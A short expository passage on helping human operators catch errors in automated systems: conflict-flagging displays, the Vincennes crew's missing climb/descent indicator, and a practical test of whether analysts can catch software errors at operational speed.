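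Better displays could also help people who look at the right information without taking it in. A screen could mark a conflict between a diagnosis and a gauge reading so that the operator doesn't have to spot it alone. Similarly, an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending would have helped the crew of the Vincennes. Such displays can warn only about conflicts that their designers anticipated, so operators would still need practice with other failures.

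Before paying for a course, a unit could test whether training can solve its problem by giving its best analysts a set of real software errors at operational speed, with the usual screens and interruptions. If they catch most of them, others can probably learn to. If they catch them only when given more time, the tempo is too high for the check to work. If they miss them even with unlimited time, either the screen lacks the information they need or people can't do the task by eye, and the unit should not count on a human check to catch those errors.
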